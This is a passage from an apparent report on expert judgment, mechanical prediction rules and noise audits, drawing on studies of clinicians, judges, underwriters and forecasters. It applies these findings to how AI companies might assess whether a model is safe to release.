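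| Illinois graduate students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported |

The random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than both in every task. So the judges' views on how much each cue mattered added little, if anything, beyond knowing whether the cue raised or lowered the prediction. But only the first and fourth tasks involved professionals. The other judges were students or people taking part in an experiment.

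The exact weights matter little because different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. Suppose one employer counts an interview twice as heavily as a test, and another does the opposite. If the two scores are unrelated, the employers' totals will still have a correlation of 0.80. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the totals will have a correlation of 0.93. The employers could therefore hire mostly the same people despite using different weights.

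Equal weights can even outperform fitted ones when there are few cases, because overfitting is then worse. *Getting more wisdom from the crowd* also notes that estimates using equal weights vary less. Dawes suggested that fitted weights need as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal ones. The Illinois study had nine students per cue (90 students and ten cues), and equal weights performed better. Goldberg had 78 patients per cue, and fitted weights were clearly better.

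### Random weights against hiring experts

*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) repeated the random-weights test with 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had interviewed and tested the candidates, rated them on seven qualities such as leadership and communication, and then given each an overall rating. Supervisors later rated how well the candidates did their jobs.

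Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings using random positive weights. In one version, they applied the same weights to every candidate. In the other, they drew new weights for each candidate to imitate an assessor with no consistent policy. They ran each version 10,000 times.

| Correlation with later job performance | Company A | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
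| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| The same random weights for all candidates | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company A, 77 percent of the fixed sets of random weights were more accurate than the psychologists. At Company B, all of them were more accurate in both periods. The psychologists did better than the constantly changing weights in most runs. Yu and Kuncel report a figure of 91.5 percent for the earlier Company B group, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.16 for both methods.

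This is strong evidence that the psychologists combined their ratings badly, but it does not show that they were useless. All seven inputs were their own ratings, so even the random formulas relied on their observations. Because the weights were positive, most formulas were also likely to rank candidates similarly. Between 23 and 30 psychologists worked on each group, and Yu and Kuncel had too few cases to study each psychologist separately, so some of the apparent inconsistency may have been steady disagreement between psychologists rather than individuals changing their standards. The figures for the best-fitting weights are too favorable because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested the weights on the same candidates.

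### When a linear formula goes wrong

All these results depend on the formula counting each cue in the right direction. If it treats a warning sign as reassuring, applying it consistently will repeat the mistake. Dawes also required each cue to affect the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the other cues. The effect doesn't have to be linear, and its size can vary from case to case.

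In the ellipse experiment, a simple formula did well even though a more complicated one set the true values. The experimenters multiplied each pair of an ellipse's three features (size, grayness and elongation) and added the products, so the effect of size depended on the other two features. But increasing any feature always increased the value, and a formula that weighted the three features equally reached 0.97. Participants averaged 0.84, even though they were told the right answer after every attempt.

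A linear formula fails completely when one cue reverses the meaning of another. Suppose half of blood donors and half of patients have type A, the rest have type B, and a hospital pairs them at random. A transfusion is safe only if the types match. Neither the donor's type nor the patient's predicts safety on its own, so no weighted sum of the two can do better than chance. A nurse who compares the labels will be right every time. In the lens model equation, *Re* and *Rs* are both 0, *C* is 1, and her accuracy is 1.

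The nurse is also following a mechanical rule, which is to refuse the transfusion if the labels differ. Strong interactions between cues are therefore an argument against adding up points, but not against rules in general. But whoever writes the rule has to know about the interaction or have enough data to find it.

A formula can also lack an important cue. Suppose a hospital uses age, diagnosis and earlier admissions to predict which patients will need to come back. If patients who live alone return far more often, a nurse who knows who lives alone may predict better than the formula. Such knowledge may explain most of the few clear wins for experts that Grove and colleagues found. Karelaia and Hogarth found another sign of it in the average *C*, which was 0.13 when judges had to work out the cues for themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied them. The hospital could add living alone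 to its formula, but only if it had recorded which patients live alone.

The scale on which a formula's inputs are measured can affect whether it beats the experts. Dawes describes a 1976 study by Robert Libby, who gave 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and asked which 30 would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74 percent of the firms on average, and the formulas that imitated them about 72 percent. Dawes knew of no other published failure of this kind of imitation, which is called bootstrapping. Goldberg then noticed that a few extreme values distorted many of the ratios. After he rescaled them, 72 percent of the formulas did better than the officers they imitated. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of the firms correctly.

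### What a rule can do without outcome data

Rules have an advantage over experts because they apply the same weights every time and because those weights can be chosen to best predict outcomes. Only choosing the best weights requires a record of past outcomes. How much each source contributes varies by task. For the Illinois students, equal weights provided the whole advantage. For Goldberg's patients, equal weights raised accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.34, while fitted weights raised it to 0.46.

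Much of that further gain did not depend on precise weights either. An earlier formula of Goldberg's added three of the eleven scores, subtracted two others, and reached 0.44. Knowing which scores to use, and whether to add or subtract each, mattered much more than refining the weights. Experts can often supply such knowledge, but in this task the equal-weights formula already used their general understanding of the scores and still did considerably worse.

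In the 1970s, Denver used equal weights to choose a new police bullet. The police wanted one that was more likely to stop an attacker, while opponents feared that it would cause worse injuries. Dawes reports that the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these factors, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one then in use, and the city adopted it. Equal weights worked partly because the choice was easy. All but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have chosen one of those eight.

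An AI company could do something similar before it had any record of harm. It could fix the weights for its test results in advance, or have reviewers judge a large set of invented test reports and build a formula from their answers. The second method would probably bring only a small gain if the reviewers were experts. It would also reproduce any mistake they shared, such as overlooking the same danger.

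Neither method would establish where to set the cut-off. Dawes defended the use of correlations by arguing that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, as when a university fills twenty places. A release decision usually concerns one AI model and whether its risk is below some limit, so it needs a well-calibrated risk estimate as well as a good ranking. Whether written thresholds for AI models share the advantages of the formulas in these studies therefore depends partly on how people choose the cut-off.

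## How much risk assessors disagree

Yu and Kuncel could not tell whether the psychologists in their hiring study kept changing their own standards or consistently disagreed with one another. The direct way to find out is a *noise audit*, in which several assessors judge the same cases independently. *Noise* means unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized both terms with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein in their 2021 book *Noise*.

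### The error equation

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, an interview by Evan Nesterak, Kahneman gives an equation that splits the error in a set of judgments into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

*Bias* is the average error, and *noise* is the standard deviation of the judgments, so noise² is their variance. Suppose three assessors put the chance that an AI model will cause serious harm at 4, 8 and 12 percent, and the true chance is 5 percent. Their errors are −1, 3 and 7 points, whose squares (1, 9 and 49) average 19.7. The assessors' average estimate is 8 percent, three points too high, so bias² is 9. Their estimates lie 4, 0 and 4 points from that average, so noise² is the average of 16, 0 and 16, or 10.7. Bias² and noise² add up to the average squared error of 19.7.

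If all three assessors had answered 8 percent, the error would have dropped to 9, even though their average would have been no closer to the truth. Reducing noise therefore improves accuracy even if the bias stays the same.

The 10.7 can also be calculated from the three estimates without knowing the true value, so noise is much easier to measure than bias when the outcome is years away or may never come. Because bias² cannot be negative, the mean squared error is at least 10.7, whatever the true chance is. An audit can therefore establish a minimum amount of error in a set of judgments before anyone knows the right answers.

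Kahneman suspects that noise is often a bigger source of error than bias. Nobody can check this for a risk whose true size is unknown, because bias can't be measured without knowing the true size.

### A small audit

Suppose three assessors read the same files on three AI models and estimate the percentage chance that each model will cause serious harm.

| Assessor | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
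|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The variance of the estimates is 2.67 for the first model and 10.67 for each of the others. The average, 8.0, is the noise variance of the whole set.

Part of this is *level noise*, which comes from some assessors giving higher estimates than others overall. The assessors' averages are 4, 8 and 6, and the variance of those three numbers is 2.67. The remaining 5.33 is *pattern noise*, which comes from assessors reacting differently to particular cases. For example, C's average matches the group's, but C rates the second model four points above the group's average for it and the third model four points below.

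The two kinds of noise need different corrections. B's estimate is four points higher than A's for every model, so adding two points to all of A's estimates and subtracting two from all of B's would make them identical. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not make C's estimates match theirs, because C disagrees with them about which model is the most dangerous.

*Occasion noise* occurs when the same person judges the same case differently at different times. With only one round of estimates, the company cannot separate it from pattern noise, so the 5.33 includes both. C's estimate for the second model may reflect a settled opinion, or C might have given a different one on another day. To find out, the company would have to give C the same files again later, preferably disguised so that C did not recognize them.

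Studies that repeat cases in this way find occasion noise. In *Noise*, a blog post about the research behind the book, Collins reports that pathologists who unknowingly saw the same biopsy twice gave severity ratings with a correlation of only 0.63. When software developers estimated the same project twice, the estimates differed by a median of 71 percent. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book, adds that some fingerprint examiners changed their conclusions when they saw the same prints again weeks later.

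If the company in the example refuses to release any model with an estimated risk above 5 percent, whether each model is released would depend on who assessed it. A would release the first and second models, C would release the first and third, and B would release none.

### Underwriters and judges

In the best-known noise audit, two of the book's authors asked underwriters at an insurance company to price identical policies. Collins explains that Kahneman and his colleagues measure noise by dividing the difference between two people's answers by the average of those answers. By this measure, quotes of $9,500 and $10,500 differ by 10 percent, and quotes of $7,250 and $12,750 differ by 55 percent.

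The median difference was 55 percent between underwriters and 43 percent between claims adjusters who set payouts on identical claims. Executives had expected about 10 percent. According to strategy+business, 828 senior executives in various industries also gave a median guess of 10 percent when asked how much experts' judgments vary.

Other companies have had similar results. Collins describes an earlier article in which Kahneman and three colleagues measured ten kinds of decision at two financial firms. The average difference was 48 percent at one and 60 percent at the other, and more experienced staff did not seem to be less noisy. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts valued the same company from the same accounts. Any two valuations differed by 44 percent on average. These figures show that managers can be badly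 wrong about how closely their staff agree, but they come from companies that agreed to an audit, so we can't use them to estimate how noisy a typical company is.

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analyzed the sentences that 208 US federal judges gave to 16 imaginary offenders. Each judge received seven facts about each offender, such as the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the criminal record and the amount of money involved. The judges could impose any combination of prison, supervision and fines. The average prison sentence was seven years.

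Differences between the cases explained 45 percent of the variation in prison time. Differences in the judges' general severity, called level noise, explained 21 percent. The remaining 34 percent came from interactions between judges and cases. About two thirds of that reflected judges' different reactions to particular features of a case, called pattern noise. The type of crime mattered most. Some judges took robbery much more seriously than fraud, while others saw less difference between them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes the same tendency in a 1974 study, in which some judges were fairly lenient with drug traffickers but harsh with white-collar offenders, and others were the reverse. In one case in that study, the most and least severe sentences were more than 17 years apart.

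Summaries of the 1981 study give different figures for the average gap between two judges' sentences in the same case. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* gives 3.5 years, UBS gives four, and Kahneman (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, gives "more than 3.5 years". The variances that Clancy and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 years among sentences for the same case. If the sentences followed a bell curve, the average gap would be about 4.9 years. But a few very long sentences would raise the standard deviation more than the average gap, so a gap of 3.5 to 4 years, at least half the average sentence, is plausible.

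The judges disagreed partly about the purpose of sentencing, not just about facts or forecasts. When Clancy and colleagues asked them what each sentence was for, no single purpose had a majority in most cases. Judges who wanted to keep an offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than those who hoped to rehabilitate him. The study is therefore good evidence that a defendant's sentence depends on his judge, but weaker evidence that judges make noisy predictions.

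The judges in the study also had much less information than they would in a real case, and nothing depended on their answers. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* deals with both problems by using an exam for early-career judges in Poland. All 232 candidates spent six and a half hours on the same court file of more than 100 pages, and their performance affected their careers. Their proposed punishments for the same defendant still ranged from a small fine to a long prison term. More information and higher stakes were clearly not enough to make them agree, although more experienced judges might have disagreed less.

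Rules can reduce disagreement. According to strategy+business, differences between US judges' sentences fell significantly after a 1984 law led to mandatory sentencing ranges, and doubled after the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory in 2005. More consistent sentences are not necessarily better, since judges could all be following a range that is too harsh.

### Seven teams, one chemical plant

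Engineers who assess industrial hazards resemble the reviewers of an AI model in some ways more than judges or underwriters do. They use data, calculation and judgment to estimate the chance of a disaster that may never have happened at the site. European researchers have tested how far such assessments agree by having several teams analyze the same plant. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes one exercise in which a nuclear safety group and a chemical company jointly assessed an ammonia store so that organizers could compare their methods and results with those of others.

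A later project, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and also used an ammonia storage plant. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Danish laboratory coordinated it. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurized tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the work of seven teams, including a consulting firm, a university and a unit of the British safety regulator.

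The organizers tried to remove avoidable differences between the teams. All the teams received the same documents, could visit the site and question its staff, and shared some assumptions. The organizers also invented a denser population around the plant. With fewer people nearby, most of the risk would have been to people far away, where the calculations are less certain, and the teams' results might have differed much more.

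Even so, Lauridsen and colleagues found that the teams' estimates of how often accidents would happen and how serious they would be differed widely. Teams that ranked accidents by probability could reach completely different conclusions from teams that used a deterministic approach, which largely ignores probability and considers what an accident would do. But the teams that used probabilities agreed well on how to rank the accidents, even though their frequency estimates differed greatly.

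Suppose one team expects a tank to rupture once in 10,000 years and a hose to leak once in 100 years. A second team expects the rupture once in a million years and the leak once in 10,000 years. Both teams will tell the plant to fix the hose first, but if the regulator allows a rupture no more than once in 100,000 years, only the second team will say that the tank is acceptable. Agreement on ranking helps a company decide where to spend its safety budget, but it helps much less in deciding whether to release an AI model, because that decision requires comparing the model's risk with a limit.

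Sibony writes in McKinsey Quarterly that people appraising staff find it easier to agree on which of two employees is better at something than on what score each should get. An AI company might likewise get more agreement by asking whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one. But to conclude that the new model was safe enough, the company would also need to know how dangerous the last one was.

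Lauridsen and colleagues attribute part of the spread to what they call operational uncertainty. Analysts choose which database of equipment failures to use, how to divide the plant into parts, and where to stop the analysis. They often make these choices before producing any numbers, and a reader of the finished analysis may not notice them. Even analysts who use the same computer program can get significantly different results.

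Teams may also understate how uncertain their estimates are. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team gave an error range for its estimate. These ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of estimates across teams. A client who hired only one team and relied on its error range would therefore have been too confident in its estimate.

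Engineers sometimes score risks instead of estimating frequencies. In failure mode and effects analysis, a common method, they rate each possible failure from one to ten for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. A fixed formula like this removes inconsistency in how judgments are combined, but not in the judgments themselves, and multiplying can magnify disagreement about the ratings. If one engineer rates a failure 7, 4 and 5 and another rates it 8, 5 and 6, they differ by only one point on each scale, but their final scores are 140 and 240.

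### Grading AI safety

Outside reviewers have started to grade AI companies' written policies for keeping risks acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published such a policy and scores policies against a list of criteria. To rely on such a grade, a reader needs to know whether another reviewer would have given the same one.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed grading a company's AI safety policy from A to F on each of seven criteria. Two of these are how likely the policy is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it, and how likely the company is to follow it. To help graders, the paper also lists 21 narrower indicators, such as whether the policy explains how its measures would reduce the risk.

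Alaga and colleagues warn that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, which might make the scores inconsistent. They also warn that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart. For example, a policy with "notable areas for improvement" gets a C, and one with "major areas for improvement" gets a D. Two graders could find the same faults in a policy and still disagree about whether those faults were notable or major.

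Tests of such a scheme should also allow for agreement by chance. If graders give almost every policy a D or an E, and use the two grades equally often, two graders will match about half the time even if they choose at random. Agreement on 60 percent of grades would then be only about 10 percentage points better than chance.

Alaga and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could submit grades in a survey, or that graders could discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. In either case, publishing each person's first, independent grades would provide a noise audit with little extra work. But the audit would measure agreement about company policies, and reviewers who agreed that a policy was good could still disagree about whether a particular model was safe to release under it.

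To measure how much its reviewers disagree, a company could give several of them the same file of test results and planned safeguards. Each reviewer would estimate the probability of a specified harm within a specified period and separately recommend whether to release the model. Asking for both would show whether the reviewers disagreed about the danger or about how much danger was acceptable, which the study of judges could not fully separate. This audit doesn't require knowing whether any harm occurred, so the company could run it right away, using files on older or invented models.

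The reviewers would have to answer before they met. Sibony points out that if the boss speaks first, the others tend to move toward the boss's answer and hold back some of their disagreement. Kahneman adds that when one person prepares a case for a meeting, that person's view gives the others something to agree on. A committee's unanimous recommendation to release a model is therefore weak evidence that its members would have reached the same view separately.

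Such an audit would still miss some of the noise, because the file depends on which dangers the testers chose to look for and how hard they pushed the model. The chemical risk estimates similarly depended on what each team chose to include in its analysis. Measuring that variation would require separate teams to test the same model from the beginning, which would cost far more than circulating a finished file.

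### When disagreement matters

Experts' errors can do harm even when they average out. An insurance company's high and low quotes may average out to about the right price, but the company loses customers when it charges too much and loses money when it charges too little. strategy+business reports that one senior executive put the annual cost of both kinds of underwriting error at hundreds of millions of dollars. In medicine, the share of breast cancers that radiologists miss on mammograms varies from none to more than half, and one radiologist's caution with a healthy patient doesn't help a woman whose cancer another radiologist missed.

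Averaging several people's judgments of the same case, as Goldberg did with his 29 psychologists, can cancel out their errors. A company that relies on one reviewer per model doesn't get that benefit, however many reviewers it employs.

Noise does not always change a decision. If a company refuses to release any model with more than a 1 percent chance of causing serious harm, it will reject a model whether a reviewer puts the chance at 20 or 60 percent. A much smaller disagreement, between 0.5 and 2 percent, would determine whether the company releases it. The error equation does not reflect this, because it counts only the size of errors. Like the percentage of correct predictions, it also treats overestimates and underestimates of risk alike.

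A more serious objection is that disagreement can be useful. Kahneman accepts this, which is why he defines noise as *unwanted* variation. Nobody wants all film critics to agree, he says, and a team of people with different expertise should make different partial judgments. If a biologist thinks a model is dangerous and a computer security specialist does not, each may be right about their own field. Averaging their answers into a moderate overall rating could hide a serious biological risk.

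Such differences are most useful when somebody can see them and ask what caused them. The spread between the seven chemical teams' results revealed more uncertainty than a single team's report would have, and it led the organizers to examine the underlying data and assumptions. If the plant's owner had picked one team at random, the result would have depended partly on luck, and the owner would have learned nothing from the disagreement. Disagreement is therefore a reason to collect several independent judgments of a risk rather than leave the judgment to one person.

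An audit's main weakness is that it cannot detect a bias all the assessors share. If three reviewers each put a model's risk at 1 percent and the true figure is 10 percent, the noise is zero but the mean squared error is 81. This could easily happen if all three relied on the same tests and those tests missed a dangerous ability. Training reviewers to think alike could make the problem harder to notice, because the audit results would improve while the shared mistake remained.

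The same weakness limits what an audit can show about rules. A mechanical rule has no noise of its own, but it can have a bias that an audit would not reveal. Suppose A, B and C in the small audit had no shared bias, so their average for each model was exactly right. Their mean squared error would then be 8.0. A rule that scored every model two points too low would be more accurate than they were, with an error of 4, but a rule that scored every model three points too low would be less accurate, with an error of 9.

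## When expert intuition can be trusted

A noise audit can show that reviewers disagree about an AI model's danger, but not which reviewer has the best judgment. A long record of checked predictions could show that, but nobody has one for disasters that have not happened. A company can still ask whether its reviewers have had a real chance to develop good judgment. Kahneman and Gary Klein describe what that requires in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein, also a psychologist, had spent much of his career studying professionals whose intuition works, while Kahneman had spent much of his documenting intuitive errors. They expected to disagree on many points but mostly agreed.

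### Fire commanders, nurses and army officers

Klein describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire, an example Collins retells in *Expertise*. They sprayed the fire twice, and the water had less effect than he expected. He could not say what was wrong, but he felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. The floor where they had been standing then collapsed into a fire below.

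Klein and two colleagues studied fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders recognized the kind of fire they were facing, imagined how the obvious response would work, and changed it or tried another if they foresaw a problem.

Other researchers interviewed nurses who could tell that a premature or sick newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they knew. The researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and compiled a list of signs, some of which had never appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used the list to train new nurses.

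Researchers in this tradition usually identify experts by their colleagues' opinions and their history of success. But a nurse can be far better than a novice and still be less accurate than a formula that uses the same signs. The interviews are therefore good evidence that experts are skilled at collecting information, but not that they are skilled at combining it.

Kahneman, by contrast, assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how the candidate would do in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate. He called this the *illusion of validity*.

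### What intuition needs

Kahneman and Klein use the social scientist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. Something in the situation brings back information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. A nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

Recognition can be skilled only under two conditions. The situation has to contain *valid cues*, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person also needs long practice in using them, with prompt, clear feedback. The second condition depends on the first, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*.

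A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse. Public information doesn't reliably predict that a share price will rise, because if it did, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Cues can be valid without making the outcome certain. A good poker player, for example, loses many hands but has learned which bets make money over time.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many did fall ill, because he had infected them.

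Even prompt and honest feedback may not be enough. In a 1991 experiment that Collins describes, 72 business students made offers for an imaginary company twenty times and saw the result each time. The best offer was zero, but only five students worked this out. Luck may have made this hard to learn, since a bad offer could still make money on a single try, just as a bad choice can turn out well in many real decisions.

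An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. According to Kahneman and Klein, people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from experience or from a mental shortcut. Their confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, and weak evidence is very consistent when it is repetitive. If a reviewer reads five reassuring reports on an AI model, all based on the same tests, the fifth may make the reviewer more confident even though it adds no new information.

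### Skill in part of a job

In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that experts' performance depends on the task as well as on the expert. Psychologists who studied decisions had mostly looked at experts on human behavior and found that they performed poorly, while those who studied thinking had mostly looked at experts in static subjects, such as physics, and were impressed.

| Performance | Professions |
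|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Good at some tasks and poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |

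Experts from several professions in the bottom row did worse than formulas in the studies of hiring, admissions and mental health. Kahneman and Klein think this is because the cues in those fields are weak. When a cue is simple and reliable, people usually find it if they get enough practice and quick feedback, so a formula adds little. That fits the medical studies, in which doctors diagnosing patients were about as accurate as the rules.

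The list is still a rough guide. Insurance analysts are in the top row, but the underwriters in Kahneman's noise audit disagreed widely about prices. The two jobs may differ, or people in a single profession may be good at only part of their work.

Kahneman and Klein believe that experts are usually skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they call *fractionated expertise*. An auditor may be good at checking the money that customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. A financial analyst may judge a firm's business prospects well but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced.

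An expert can easily miss the boundary between such tasks. The analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term predictions about the firm, and the confidence this builds carries over to long-term predictions, where feedback is slow, sparse and ambiguous. People seem to know their limits better in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. For example, structural engineers tend to refer questions about unfamiliar materials to someone else.

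### Weather and world politics

Weather forecasters show how good human probability estimates can become. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the research and found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, while most other people were overconfident. When people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2 percent of the time, the ranges missed it 20 to 50 percent of the time. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) also concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and temperature.

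A weather forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and does this hundreds of times a year. This feedback is probably why forecasters are so good at estimating probabilities, although Lichtenstein and colleagues could not rule out that the cause was special instructions or something about the quantities forecasters predict.

Political experts get much less practice of this kind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for his 2005 book. A typical question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, though they beat a group of undergraduates. Neither years of experience nor forecasting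 within their own specialty made a difference.

Tetlock did find that "hedgehogs", who explained everything by one big idea, made worse forecasts than "foxes", who drew on many small ones. When events surprised them, foxes changed their estimates by about 59 percent of the amount probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. Many of the experts therefore learned little even from the feedback they received.

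Later evidence suggests that Kahneman and Klein went too far in 2009 when they concluded from this study that long-range political forecasting is impossible. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked as far as 25 years ahead. The participants had estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997, how likely various borders were to change.

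The scoring used the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

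The specialists on nuclear weapons also overestimated the danger less than the other forecasters did, which counts against the suspicion that experts exaggerate the risks they study. But only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were such specialists. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the specialists' lead depends heavily on those three cases.

Practice with scoring seems to improve forecasts. The US intelligence community sponsored a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, and a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers won it. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the team's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50 percent for 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. The team's forecasters were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. The top 2 percent, whom the team called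 *superforecasters*, kept their lead the following year.

However, the questions suited this kind of learning. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organizers chose ones whose reasonable answers lay between 10 and 90 percent. An excellent record on such questions does not show that a forecaster can tell a risk of one in a hundred from a risk of one in ten thousand.

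### Judging an AI model, task by task

Judging whether an AI model is safe to release involves several tasks, and they offer very different chances to learn.

| Task | When the answer comes | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way past a safeguard | Often within hours | Clear if an attack works, unclear if none does |
| Predicting whether the model will complete a test task | Within days | Clear |
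| Predicting what models will be able to do next year | After a year | Fairly clear, if the tests still work |
| Judging whether safeguards will hold after release | Over months | Partial, because some misuse goes unnoticed |
| Judging the chance of a catastrophe after release | Perhaps never | Very little information from any one release |

People who attack safeguards for a living learn much as chess players do. They can try hundreds of attacks in a week and see at once which ones work, so their hunches about where a safeguard is weak deserve some trust. They have less opportunity to learn when a safeguard is sound, because an attack can fail even when there is a flaw. They could therefore be excellent at finding flaws and still have little skill at judging whether any remain.

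For catastrophes, even the first condition may not hold. A model that gives good answers to questions about making a weapon is presumably more dangerous than one that doesn't, so plausible cues exist. But nobody has been able to check how strongly such test results predict actual harm. The harm also depends on what people do with the model, and Shanteau found that experts were weakest at judging human behavior.

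Reviewers also get little practice. Suppose one reviewer thinks each release has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 5 percent. The probability of twenty releases without a catastrophe is about 82 percent if the first is right and about 36 percent if the second is. Such a record would therefore favor the first reviewer's estimate only modestly, and a company with four releases a year would need five years to collect it. If the two estimates were 0.1 and 1 percent, the same record would hardly distinguish them.

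Small risks also accumulate. If each release in the example has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, twenty releases have an 18 percent chance of causing at least one. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast risk adds up, and a reviewer who considers one release at a time has no particular reason to calculate the cumulative risk.

By the end of those five years, the early cases might teach the reviewer little about the latest model. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates are closer to four months. Even at the slower rate, models could handle tasks eight times as long after one year. Kahneman and Klein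 mention firefighters facing a fire in a skyscraper whose heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged. They may have fought hundreds of fires and still have no experience of how this building will behave.

### Near misses

A company might try to learn from near misses, such as a user getting past two of a model's four safeguards before the third stops the attempt. Near misses happen more often than disasters and the company finds out about them sooner, so they could give reviewers some of the practice they lack.

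But one reviewer may conclude from a near miss that the safeguards worked, and another that half of them failed. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues note that forecasters whose predictions fail often defend themselves by claiming that the event almost happened. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested the effect of such claims by rescoring their long-range forecasts as if history had gone differently. When they counted Iran as having acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' advantage grew, but it disappeared when they assumed that a nuclear war had taken place. The choice of which near misses to count can therefore determine who appears to have good judgment.

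Reviewers could avoid much of this problem by making predictions before they know the outcomes. For instance, they could estimate how many users will get past two safeguards in the next three months, then compare their estimates with the actual number. This would train them to judge the safeguards, but it would help them judge catastrophes only if the events that nearly cause harm resemble the ones that do.

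The company also has to look for near misses. If reviewers decide a danger is negligible and the company therefore stops monitoring for it, the company will record few incidents, and the reviewers may take that as proof that they were right. Like the doctor on the typhoid ward, they would be learning from evidence that their own judgment had shaped.

### How well AI experts have forecast progress

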